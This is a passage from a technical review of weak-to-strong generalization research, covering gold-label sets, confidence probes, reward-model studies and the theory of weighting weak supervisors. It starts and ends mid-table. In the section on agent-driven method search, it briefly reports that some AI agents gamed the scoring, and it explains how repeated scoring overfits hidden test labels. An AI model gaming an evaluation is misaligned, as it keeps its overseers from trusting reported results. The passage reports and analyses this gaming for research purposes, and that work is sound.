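| WinoGrande | 40,938 | 89.80 | 82.99 |

The smallest dataset did about as well as a dataset more than seven times its size, and the largest did worst. On SciQ, using the WinoGrande labels was no better than using no auxiliary labels. Nobody varied the number of labels within a dataset, so even 3,370 questions may be more than necessary.

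Research on simpler classifiers suggests that it could be. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. With trivia questions, 160 labeled examples were enough for robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. Probes on larger models needed fewer examples.

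A probe like this would also make the experiment cleaner, because the gold labels could then improve the student only by helping to select better labels.

### How far the classifier transfers

Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on ARC alone and measured its AUC, as a percentage, on five other datasets. The middle column shows the AUC of a classifier trained on the same dataset it was tested on.

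| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| BoolQ | 85.1 | 79.0 |
| CosmosQA | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| WinoGrande | 73.4 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 47.7 |

Transfer from ARC to SciQ is nearly perfect, but the two datasets have much in common. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017), which introduced SciQ, reports that people shown a SciQ question and a real science exam question picked out the exam question only 55% of the time. ARC also consists of school science questions, so using its labels for SciQ barely changes the task.

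On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the ARC classifier does slightly worse than guessing. Transfer is weakest on GSM8K and WinoGrande, the two hard datasets in the test, which weakens the claim in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that P(IK) generalizes across difficulties.

GSM8K differs from ARC in subject as well as difficulty, and the subject may matter more. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, trained on trivia, also did little better than chance on GSM8K (AUCs from 0.50 to 0.60), though they transferred well to simple arithmetic and to facts about cities. Within mathematics, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Gold labels for easier problems in the same subject would probably produce a better classifier for hard problems than labels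 from a general-purpose benchmark.

Mixing several auxiliary tasks is another option. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and got an AUC of 0.62 on GSM8K. Training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and a word-prediction task raised the AUC to 0.75, without any GSM8K labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports better transfer after training on three datasets together, although GPT-2 models gained only 0.3 to 5.2 points of AUC.

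The selective method uses a fixed cutoff of 0.8, so it needs scores that mean the same thing on a new task, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. Kadavath and colleagues found that the meaning of the scores often changed between tasks. Their trivia-trained classifier gave uniformly low scores on the word-prediction task, where a cutoff of 0.8 would have selected almost nothing. On GSM8K, the classifier trained on more tasks changed from underconfident to overconfident. Overconfidence is worse for this method because the student would then train on its own mistakes. Lang and colleagues don't report how many target questions passed their cutoff or how often the student's answers to them were right.

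Transfer may also depend on the model family. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes between three datasets without retraining them. The probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome for a Llama model, but none of it for Gemma and Qwen models, although the Qwen probe had little advantage to begin with. Lang and colleagues tried only one student, an older and larger Qwen model.

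Gold labels from easier tasks are harder to use well when the target data contains misleading cues. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on gold labels for simple comparisons between numbers and used it to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. In some versions, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In another experiment, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, so a good method should be confident only about the mathematics. Neither this probe nor any method without gold labels did reliably well, and combining the two approaches helped only partly. They didn't test a P(IK) classifier, which is meant for this kind of mixture. The mixture doesn't arise in SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, because every question in them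 has an answer that the experimenters can check.

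## Reward modeling and chat preferences

The gold labels for chat preferences are people's choices between two responses, and someone else might have chosen differently. These choices are hard to predict, even for larger models. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) finetuned a half-billion-parameter model on human choices, and it predicted further choices correctly 62.5% of the time. A model 14 times larger reached only 65.7%.

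Several studies have combined gold and weak labels on tasks of this kind, but their gold sets are rarely small. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff et al., 2024) used the smallest, some with about 1,000 comparisons. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang et al., 2024) used up to 175,000. Two other studies trained models to judge something more specific than a chat response. *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (Da Silva, Yan et al., 2024) trained models to judge whether another model had correctly identified a cause and its effect in a text. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) trained models to judge single steps of reasoning about biology.

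| Study | Gold labels | Source of the weak labels | Gold-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauptvogel and colleagues | About 900 to 14,500 comparisons | Simple rules, such as preferring the longer response | Yes |
| He and colleagues | 43,750 or 175,000 comparisons | The student itself | Yes |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 30%, 50% or 80% of their human judgments | An earlier model of the same size | Not for the final student |
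| Afzali and colleagues | About 21,000 comparisons in one main experiment | A model with 125 or 500 million parameters | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Final answers, but no reasoning steps | A model eight times the student's size, and three smaller ones | Only for final answers |

None of these studies reports PGR. Only the study by Afzali and colleagues has a real weak-to-strong gap, meaning that all its weak labels come from a model smaller than the student.

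### Rules as the weak supervisor

Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote rules that marked a response as better if it was longer, harder to read, more positive in tone or less varied in vocabulary, or if it had more numbers. A program called Snorkel estimated how reliable each rule was and combined the rules' outputs into one weak label with a confidence score. The researchers used the gold labels to find the rules, calibrate Snorkel and train the reward model. They then added the weak labels with the highest confidence scores to the gold ones and varied how many they added.

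The table shows the best result for each gold set. The scores are F1, which reflects both false positives and false negatives and is close to accuracy here. People chose the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and in MT-Bench. The "gold" labels in UltraFeedback come from ratings by GPT-4, an AI model.

| Dataset | Gold comparisons | Accuracy of the rules | Gold labels only | Best with weak labels | Weak labels added |
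|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 53.0 | 59.5 | No improvement | – |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 53.0 | 56.1 | No improvement | – |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 56.6 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 1,890 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated ratings | 2,863 | 64.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 323 |
| MT-Bench | About 900 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 16,522 |

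On HH-RLHF, the rules were hardly better than guessing, and they helped only when the gold-only model was hardly better than guessing too. The UltraFeedback gains look better but are hard to believe. With the recalculated ratings, 323 weak labels raised the score by 2 points, while doubling the gold set raised it by about 2.5. By Xu and colleagues' formula for valuing noisy labels, 323 labels that are 75% accurate are as informative as 61 gold ones. Most of the 2 points is therefore probably chance, especially since the researchers tried many amounts of weak data and the table shows the best result.

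The MT-Bench results are more convincing. Hauptvogel and colleagues had two language models write new responses and labeled these with the rules. Every run with weak labels beat the gold-only baseline, and the best student scored well above both the rules and that baseline. However, the test set had only 386 comparisons, so the score has a standard error of about 2 points. The rules also suited this dataset unusually well, since the rule that prefers the longer response was right 70% of the time when it applied, compared with 52% on HH-RLHF.

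### Models that label their own training data

He et al. trained a reward model on gold comparisons and had it label several hundred thousand more. They kept the labels it was at least 80% confident in, trained it again on those and the gold labels, and repeated the process three times. The figures below are average accuracies on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

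| Student | Gold comparisons | Gold labels only | With its own labels added | Gold labels for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |

If we treat the gold-only model as the supervisor, the ratio used for PGR is 88% for Llama and 76% for Gemma. But the supervisor and student are the same model, so the gap measures the value of more gold labels, not of a more capable student.

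The size of the gold set also affects how large the gain can be. He and colleagues gave Llama only a sixteenth of the data, or 43,750 comparisons, because training it on more gold labels left little room for improvement. A similar experiment with a few hundred comparisons might show a larger gain, or the model's first labels might be too poor to build on.

Repeated training on the gold labels could explain part of the improvement. Each round continues from the previous model and repeats the whole gold set, so the final Llama model has trained on the gold labels four times. The main comparison doesn't include a control trained on them equally often without weak labels. This control would be especially useful for Gemma, which scored close to chance after its first pass through 175,000 gold comparisons and may just have needed more training.

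Da Silva and colleagues used one round of self-labeling. They trained an evaluator on part of their human judgments, had it label the rest, and kept the most confident 75% of labels in each class. They then trained a new evaluator of the same size on the gold and weak labels. This evaluator supplied the reward for finetuning another model, FLAN-T5-Large, with reinforcement learning to extract causes and effects.

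When the evaluator was trained with half the human judgments, 68.9% of the extractions were valid, compared with 68.4% with 30% of the judgments and 68.3% with all of them. Without reinforcement learning, 64.4% were valid. The researchers conclude that weak labels can replace half the human work, but they didn't run reinforcement learning with an evaluator trained on the smaller gold sets alone. In a separate test, shrinking the training set had only a small effect on how often the evaluator agreed with people, so the weak labels may have been unnecessary.

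The results for every gold-set size were within one standard error, about 0.9 points, of the result for the full set. The measure also depends on the gold labels, because the evaluator that judged the final extractions was trained on all the human judgments.

Self-labeling doesn't require pairs of responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward threshold from a small set of gold comparisons, then labels single responses "winning" if they score above it and "losing" if they score below. This lets researchers use ordinary collections of example answers as extra data.

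### A small model labels for a larger one

Afzali and colleagues come closest to the original weak-to-strong design. They train a small annotator on 30% of the human comparisons, and it labels the other 70%. A larger model then trains on the weak labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot to make preferred responses more likely, without a separate reward model. Each comparison has a weight in this training:

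weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the probability the annotator assigns to the response it prefers. A label with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.8, and one with 55% confidence gets 0.1.

A student's score is how often an independent reward model rates the student's response higher than the one it would have given before DPO. The figures below are averages over four student sizes on HH-RLHF. All three methods label the same comparisons.

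| Student family | Human labels | Weak labels, earlier method | Weak labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3B to 13B | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | 67.3 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

The weighted method beat a student trained only on the annotator's gold labels at every data split tested. With human labels for 20% of the data, or about 14,000 comparisons, it scored 70.3%, slightly more than the 69.7% from DPO with human labels for all of the data.

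Surprisingly, an imitation of human choices worked better than the choices themselves, but the score seems to depend little on label quality. In the earlier method, the small Qwen annotator agreed with people on only 52.6% of comparisons. The 7B student trained on those nearly random labels still scored 72.0%, compared with 71.1% for human labels.

This may be because the students face different opponents. Before DPO, each student trains on the responses that its labels mark as better. Students with poor labels therefore start DPO from a worse model, which is easier to beat if it is also their opponent in the test. A fairer test would compare every student with the same opponent.

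The human-label baseline also differs between tables. In what appears to be the same experiment, the OPT-1.3B student trained on human labels scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another. The weighted method scores 69.9%, so whether it beats human labels depends on which table is used. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two baseline scores are 71.1% and 61.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points deserve little confidence.

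The better evidence for using confidence comes from students that share an annotator. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% when it trained on only the most confident 30% of the weak labels, compared with 63.2% when it trained on all of them. For OPT-1.3B, the scores were 67.7% and 65.9%. Burns and colleagues also found that confidence filtering helped on language tasks when about 60% of the labels were correct, which is close to the annotators' accuracy here of about 63%.

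More gold labels made little difference to the annotator. When Afzali and colleagues gave the OPT-125M annotator 50% of the human comparisons instead of 10%, its average accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.9%. On HH-RLHF, this meant using about 35,000 gold labels instead of 7,000.

### Using final answers to label reasoning steps

Chan and colleagues trained a student, Qwen3-4B, to score each step in an argument about how switching off one gene affects another. They had no gold labels for the steps because having experts check every one is expensive, but a laboratory result provides the final answer.

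To make weak labels from that answer, they gave it to Qwen3-32B and had the model judge each step under three prompts. Three smaller models also continued the argument from each step several times, and each model's judgment was that the step was correct if at least half of its continuations reached the right answer. The final label was the majority vote of these six judgments. This isn't weak-to-strong training in the usual sense, because the main judge is much larger than the student and all six judgments rely on the answer.

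The researchers also estimated which labels were reliable without any gold steps. For each step, they measured how well the six labelers agreed:

agreement = 1 − variance of the six labels

A unanimous vote scores 1, a vote of five to one scores 0.86, and an even split scores 0.75. A second measure averages the agreement of the 20 most similar steps, on the theory that a label is more trustworthy if the labelers also agree about similar steps. These two measures were used to choose 100,000 arguments with a balance of reliable and unreliable steps.

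The student chose the best of eight arguments for each test question. On a type of cell that it hadn't trained on, the selected 100,000 examples gave an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000, so selection greatly reduced the training data but added little accuracy. On a second biology task, one selected set was ahead by 84.5% to 83.4%. The published percentages suggest that the test had 290 questions, in which case the gap would be three questions.

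A model finetuned directly on the final answers averaged 60.4 on the four cell types, while the full weakly labeled set gave 68.5. The finetuned model is the closest thing to a gold-only baseline, but the comparison favors the weak labels because that model had one attempt at each question instead of eight.

### When the gap is too small for PGR

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does report PGR for reward models trained on public preference data. Its students train only on weak labels, but the results show what PGR looks like when supervisor and student are almost equally good. The supervisor is a 1B model in the Llama experiments and a 1.7B model in the Qwen experiments, and the student is an 8B model in both. The accuracies below are averages over three seeds.

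| Models | Dataset | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 32% |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | 99% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | 73% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −88% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 173% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −89% |

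The Qwen student on UltraFeedback has a PGR of −89% because it scored 0.4 points below its supervisor. On Anthropic Helpful, the gap between the Qwen supervisor and the ceiling is 0.26 points, or about six of the 2,332 test comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, the gap is 0.08 points, or one comparison in 1,222, and the confidence loss has a PGR of 1,537.5%. Gaps this small make PGR uninformative, so accuracy is the only useful measure for these pairs of models.

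The gap can be negative when the test data differ from the training data. The Qwen ceiling model, trained on gold labels from HelpSteer3, scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while its small supervisor scored 59.4%. A student that did worse than its supervisor would then have a positive PGR.

Le and colleagues also tried early stopping on HelpSteer3, with 1,771 comparisons set aside for validation. Early stopping raised the Llama student's PGR from 32% to 47%, a 15-point gain, compared with 5 points in the 2023 study. But accuracy rose by less than 0.8 points, or seven of the 915 test comparisons. Le and colleagues don't say whether the validation labels were gold or weak.

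Le and colleagues got a better result without gold labels by adding a penalty during weak training for moving the student's final-layer activations away from their original values. This raised PGR to 67% in the same experiment. They then froze the students and fitted a linear probe to each with gold HelpSteer3 labels. The probe was 4.1 points more accurate on the student trained with the penalty than on the naive one. The accuracy of a gold-fitted last layer on preference data therefore depends on how the weak training was done.

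### Searching for methods with gold scores

Wen and colleagues reached a much higher PGR on chat preferences with a student that trained on no gold labels. They used gold labels to score methods, and AI agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both trained on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, but on different examples. The test included other comparisons from these datasets, as well as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

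Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days (800 hours in total), at a cost of about $18,000. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared their findings and code. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

The agents had more freedom than the researchers, who only tuned methods from earlier papers. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods.

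| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Weight examples by agreement with an unsupervised probe, then refine the student without labels | 0.93 |
| Estimate the supervisor's error rates and compute corrected labels | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 |
| Train on the supervisor's most confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
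| Soften the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

The 0.97 method doesn't seem to be among them. The score of 0.68 is striking for such a simple method, which trains for two epochs on the confident half of the data, then for three epochs on all of it at a lower learning rate. Training on confident weak labels was one of the methods the researchers had hand-tuned, so adding a second stage appears to have roughly tripled the best result.

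### Weighting examples by agreement with a probe

The 0.93 method uses a linear probe to look for a sign of the right answer in the student's activations before any finetuning. The student reads each pair of responses in both orders, and the probe learns from the activations to give consistent and confident answers. If it gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give A the same chance when A comes second. This training requires no labels, gold or weak.

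The probe separates the pairs into two groups but can't tell which group means "A is better". The method settles this by choosing the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then gives each example a weight:

- If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences.
- If they disagree, the weight is the lower of the two, multiplied by a small number ε.

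Suppose the probe is 90% confident, the supervisor is 70% confident and ε is 0.1. The example gets a weight of 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree. The student trains on a new sample of the data that favors examples with a high weight, so few of its training labels contradict the probe.

Unlike the correctness predictor of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, this probe uses the internal representations of the student instead of the supervisor and needs no gold labels. Its weakness is that a consistent and confident answer can still be wrong. The probe could find another property that distinguishes the responses, such as length.

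It is unknown how much of the 0.93 comes from the weights, because the method includes two other steps. After the weighted training, the method makes small random changes to the student and keeps adjusting it in the directions that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the responses. It also combines 16 separately trained students.

### Estimating the supervisor's errors

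The method with a PGR of 0.78 corrects weak labels instead of discounting them. It starts with the untrained student's own opinion of each pair, based on several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on pairs of that kind and combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better)

Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such pairs, the corrected chance for A is

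0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The corrected label still favors A. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the probability of A falls to 0.17 and the label becomes B.

The error rates depend on four features of each pair: the supervisor's confidence, the average strength of the student's preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the student and supervisor agree. The method chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most likely. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and its improved predictions help estimate the error rates again. The method runs this cycle twice.

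Without gold labels, the estimates depend on the student's predictions. If the student is confidently wrong about some kind of response, the method will estimate that the supervisor is unreliable there and change labels that were right. A small gold set could catch this. With 100 gold comparisons, one could measure an overall error rate of 30% with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The full error model has only ten parameters, so a few hundred comparisons might be enough to fit it directly. Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

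### Why unlimited scoring supplies gold labels

The experimenters had removed the gold labels from the agents' computers, but the agents could still request as many PGR scores as they liked, and every score depends on those labels. After many choices based on these scores, the final method is fitted to that particular test set, as a trained model is fitted to its training data.

Luck alone can produce a noticeable gain. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, any two give different answers on 10% of the questions, and the test has 2,000 questions. The highest-scoring method will appear about 1.25 points more accurate than it is. If the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart in accuracy, that adds about 12 points of PGR. Agents that build each new method on the previous winner can gain more from luck, because each round selects again using the same labels.

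Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

An error of this size can't explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes the last few points hard to interpret. The ceiling is also uncertain, because part of the test came from datasets that the ceiling model hadn't trained on. Le and colleagues found that gold-trained reward models can do poorly on new preference data. If the ceiling model did poorly on those datasets, a PGR near 1 would be easier to reach.

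Using gold labels to choose a method has one advantage over using them to train a student. If the method also works on the next task, that task may need no gold labels.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on judging whether math and programming solutions were correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the scores.

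| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat preferences | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method's 0.47 on code was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second method relies heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

These results are the strongest evidence that the agents found something more general than a way to do well on one test. However, they aren't completely independent of gold labels. The researchers didn't allow changes to the methods, but they allowed the settings to be tuned for each new dataset, and they don't say which labels guided the tuning.

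The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's training system and data about which chat responses people found helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two accounts disagree about which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", which would be the one with a PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues identify it as the method that estimates the supervisor's error rates, which scored 0.78. They are more likely to be right, because they name the method and explain the failure by how it works. The Sonnet result therefore doesn't show whether the best method would have worked at that scale.

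According to the researchers, the untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for a one-token answer, "A" or "B". They suspect that this answer captured only part of the model's knowledge, and that letting it reason before choosing might have produced a stronger signal.

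## Weighting and calibrating weak supervisors with gold labels

Most of the experiments so far had one weak supervisor. With several, a few gold labels could help decide how much each should influence the student. Li and Cai prove that the obvious approach, giving more weight to supervisors that are more accurate on the gold labels, can go badly wrong. They also work out how many gold labels it takes to choose the weights properly.

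Their results are mathematical and concern a simple kind of student. There is very little evidence from language models. One experiment that set weights from measured performance reports PGR, but not the number of gold labels used to set them.

### Why a supervisor's accuracy isn't enough

In the main version of the theory, the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and fits only a linear last layer, by least squares. It can therefore learn only patterns the representation can express. If a supervisor overrates long answers and the representation encodes length, the student learns to overrate long answers too. If the supervisor's mistakes depend on something the representation doesn't encode, the student can't learn them, and with enough data they average out.

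A supervisor's mean squared error therefore has two parts, and only one of them reaches the student:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = A + inherited part

A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, because its representation can't express the whole answer. The student beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, A is 2 and the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of components of 4 and 1. If the student filters out the larger component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it inherits the larger component instead, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors' average. The supervisors' accuracy is the same in both cases.

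With several supervisors, the student trains on a weighted average of their labels, and the formula becomes

student's error = A + Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ Γⱼₖ

The weights w add up to 1. Γⱼₖ is the average product of the inherited errors of supervisors j and k, so it is positive if they tend to err in the same direction and negative if their errors tend to cancel.

Weighting supervisors by accuracy uses their total error, but the weights should depend on the error the student inherits. Suppose supervisor 1 has an inherited error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 100, while supervisor 2 has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.01, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate average of their labels gives supervisor 1 a weight of only 1%. The student would do best with a weight of 99%, because it filters out nearly all of supervisor 1's error. Weighting by accuracy therefore makes the student's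 error above A about 99 times what it would be with the best weights.

The formula is exact only for least squares. Regularization and early stopping also shrink the student's predictions, and a supervisor's errors can offset that shrinkage. For example, if the right answer is 1 and the student learns only half of any value it is taught, a supervisor that wrongly outputs 2 trains the student to output 1.

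### Two worlds that unlabeled data can't tell apart

Nobody can calculate the inherited errors without knowing the right answers. Li and Cai show with a small example that unlimited unlabeled data can't replace those answers.

Every input has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. The student's representation includes u and z but not v. The two supervisors always give these answers:

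- Supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- Supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

In world A the right answer is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. If supervisor 1 has weight t and supervisor 2 has weight 1 − t, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z in either world. Its lack of v adds 1 to its error, and so does the irrelevant z, which both supervisors include. The rest depends on how close 4t − 2 is to the right coefficient of u:

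error in world A = 2 + (4t − 2.5)²

error in world B = 2 + (4t − 1.5)²

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with the other world's best weights | 3 | 3 |
| Student's error with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 alone | 4.25 | 8.25 |

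The inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so no method can identify the right weights without gold labels. Equal weights are the safest choice, with a loss of 0.25 in either world. No method can determine without gold labels whether training on supervisor 1 alone helps either, because that student is worse than its supervisor in world A and better in world B.

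A few gold labels are enough to estimate the right coefficient, by multiplying each label by u and averaging the products. With n error-free labels, the expected extra error from using this estimate is 1/n, so with five labels it already does better than equal weights.

### How many gold labels the weights need

For m supervisors, the gold labels have to settle at most m − 1 quantities, one for each independent difference between the students that the supervisors would produce. Li and Cai prove that the expected extra error, compared with the best possible weights, is at most

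v² × d / n

Here n is the number of gold labels, v² is a bound on the average squared label, and d is the number of unsettled quantities. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation, so choosing weights can take far fewer gold labels than training the student on gold labels.

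Suppose there are five supervisors and the labels are +1 and −1, so v² is 1. The extra squared error is then at most 0.04 with 100 gold labels, 0.03 with the 135 in Mallen and Belrose's best mixture, and 0.01 with 400.

The number d is smaller if someone knows the exact rule by which each supervisor was trained, because they can then infer part of the truth from the supervisors' answers. This doesn't apply to language models. Fewer labels are also enough if the best mixture puts all the weight on one supervisor. In simulations where the weights couldn't be negative, going from 2 to 512 supervisors raised the extra error about 14-fold when the best mixture used only one supervisor, but about 500-fold when it used all of them.

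Gold labels can also be used to decide whether a student will beat its supervisors. In another simulation, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to answer up to 256 such questions with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. When the questions were all copies of one another, about 100 labels were enough, however many questions there were. When the questions were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

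These figures assume that the gold examples cover the inputs that matter. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the data, 100 randomly chosen gold examples will miss it 37% of the time.

The theory requires a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, which excludes ordinary finetuning. To get around this, one could finetune a separate student on each supervisor's labels and average the students' predictions, using gold labels to set the weights. The bound holds for any fixed set of predictions, however the students were trained, but one would have to run every student.

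### When the combination beats gold labels alone

Gold labels that only set weights can't remove the errors that remain in the best mixture of supervisors. Training on gold labels alone has no such limit, so it eventually wins. For normally distributed data and a task that the student can represent fully, Li and Cai compare the two:

weak and gold labels: R + (σ² + R) × k / (n − k − 1)

gold labels only: at least σ² × D / n

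R is the error of the best mixture, σ² is the noise in the gold labels, k is the number of differences to settle, and D is the effective dimension of the task. The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's simulations, where R is 0.1, σ² is 1, k is 8 and the student has 50 equally important features.

| Gold labels | Weak and gold labels | Gold labels only, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
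| 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Combining weak supervisors with gold labels outperformed using gold labels alone until about 400 gold labels were available. When the task depended mainly on a few features, a well-tuned gold-only method overtook the combination after a few dozen gold labels. GPT-4o-mini's result on MMLU suggests that strong pretrained models are closer to this second case on familiar tasks.

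The comparison doesn't cover methods that also train the chosen student on the gold labels, as sequential finetuning does. This extra training could correct errors that the best mixture leaves, so weak labels might stay useful for longer than the table suggests.

Li and Cai ran all their experiments on simulated data and didn't test a language model. They extend the theory to students fitted on finite samples and to tasks with more than two classes. In one simulation with groups of ten supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open which kind of error is more typical of real supervisors.

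### Why other theories reach different conclusions

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a harder case, with no gold labels for the target task. The learner has weak labels for that task and the answers a strong model gives before being adapted to it, both of which are biased. The paper proves that training on a mixture of the two is generally not consistent, meaning some error remains even with unlimited data.

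If the right answer is 10 and two weak supervisors average 12 and 11, every weighted average of the two is between 11 and 12, so no weighting gives the right answer. If they average 12 and 9, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give exactly 10, but finding those weights requires some knowledge of the right answer.

Somerstep and colleagues show that a second approach, label refinement, has the same problem. The strong model sees some weakly labeled examples in its prompt and writes new labels, but the examples don't completely rule out wrong interpretations of the task. Somerstep and colleagues also find a consistent procedure that needs no gold labels for the task, though they consider it impractical. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds example, because they assume that the strong model already has every concept the task requires and only uses them in the wrong proportions. That assumption supplies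 the information that Li and Cai get from gold labels.

The oldest and most optimistic result comes from *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020), which uses weak labels to learn a representation and then fits the final predictor to gold labels. With enough weak labels, the predictor's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of gold labels, instead of the usual 1/√n. Doubling the gold labels then cuts the excess error by half instead of 29%.

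The faster guaranteed rate requires many weak labels. If the weak labels are categories and the model learns them at the usual rate, their number has to grow with the square of n, the number of gold labels, so doubling the gold labels requires four times as many weak ones. If the weak labels are continuous, their number has to grow with the fourth power of n. When the number of weak labels grows only in proportion to n, the guarantee is no better than the usual rate.

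Robinson and colleagues avoid the problem of bias because their final predictor never has to reproduce a weak label. The weak labels can even come from a different task, such as predicting which hashtags people gave a photo. But their proof assumes that a representation that is good for the weak labels also makes the gold labels highly predictable. They measure excess error against the best predictor that uses such a representation, so a poor representation would still limit the result.

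This is close to what Burns and colleagues did when they fitted a new last layer to a weakly trained student. It suggests that gold labels can help more when used to train part of the student than when used to set weights, provided there are enough to fit that part.

### Setting supervisors' weights in practice

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing supervisor weights based on gold labels in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*. Their student model, Llama-2-7B, had to extract details such as times and place names from requests to a home assistant. Five supervisors, with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 2,000 gold examples and then labeled 2,000 more.

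For each supervisor, the table shows the score of a student taught by that supervisor alone, with the confidence loss, and the weight Cui and colleagues gave the supervisor when they combined all five. Scores are F1 in percent, with partial credit for near matches. The ceiling is 74.8.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Student's PGR | Weight in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
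| Pythia-1.4B | 68.0 | 69.1 | 17% | 0.2 |
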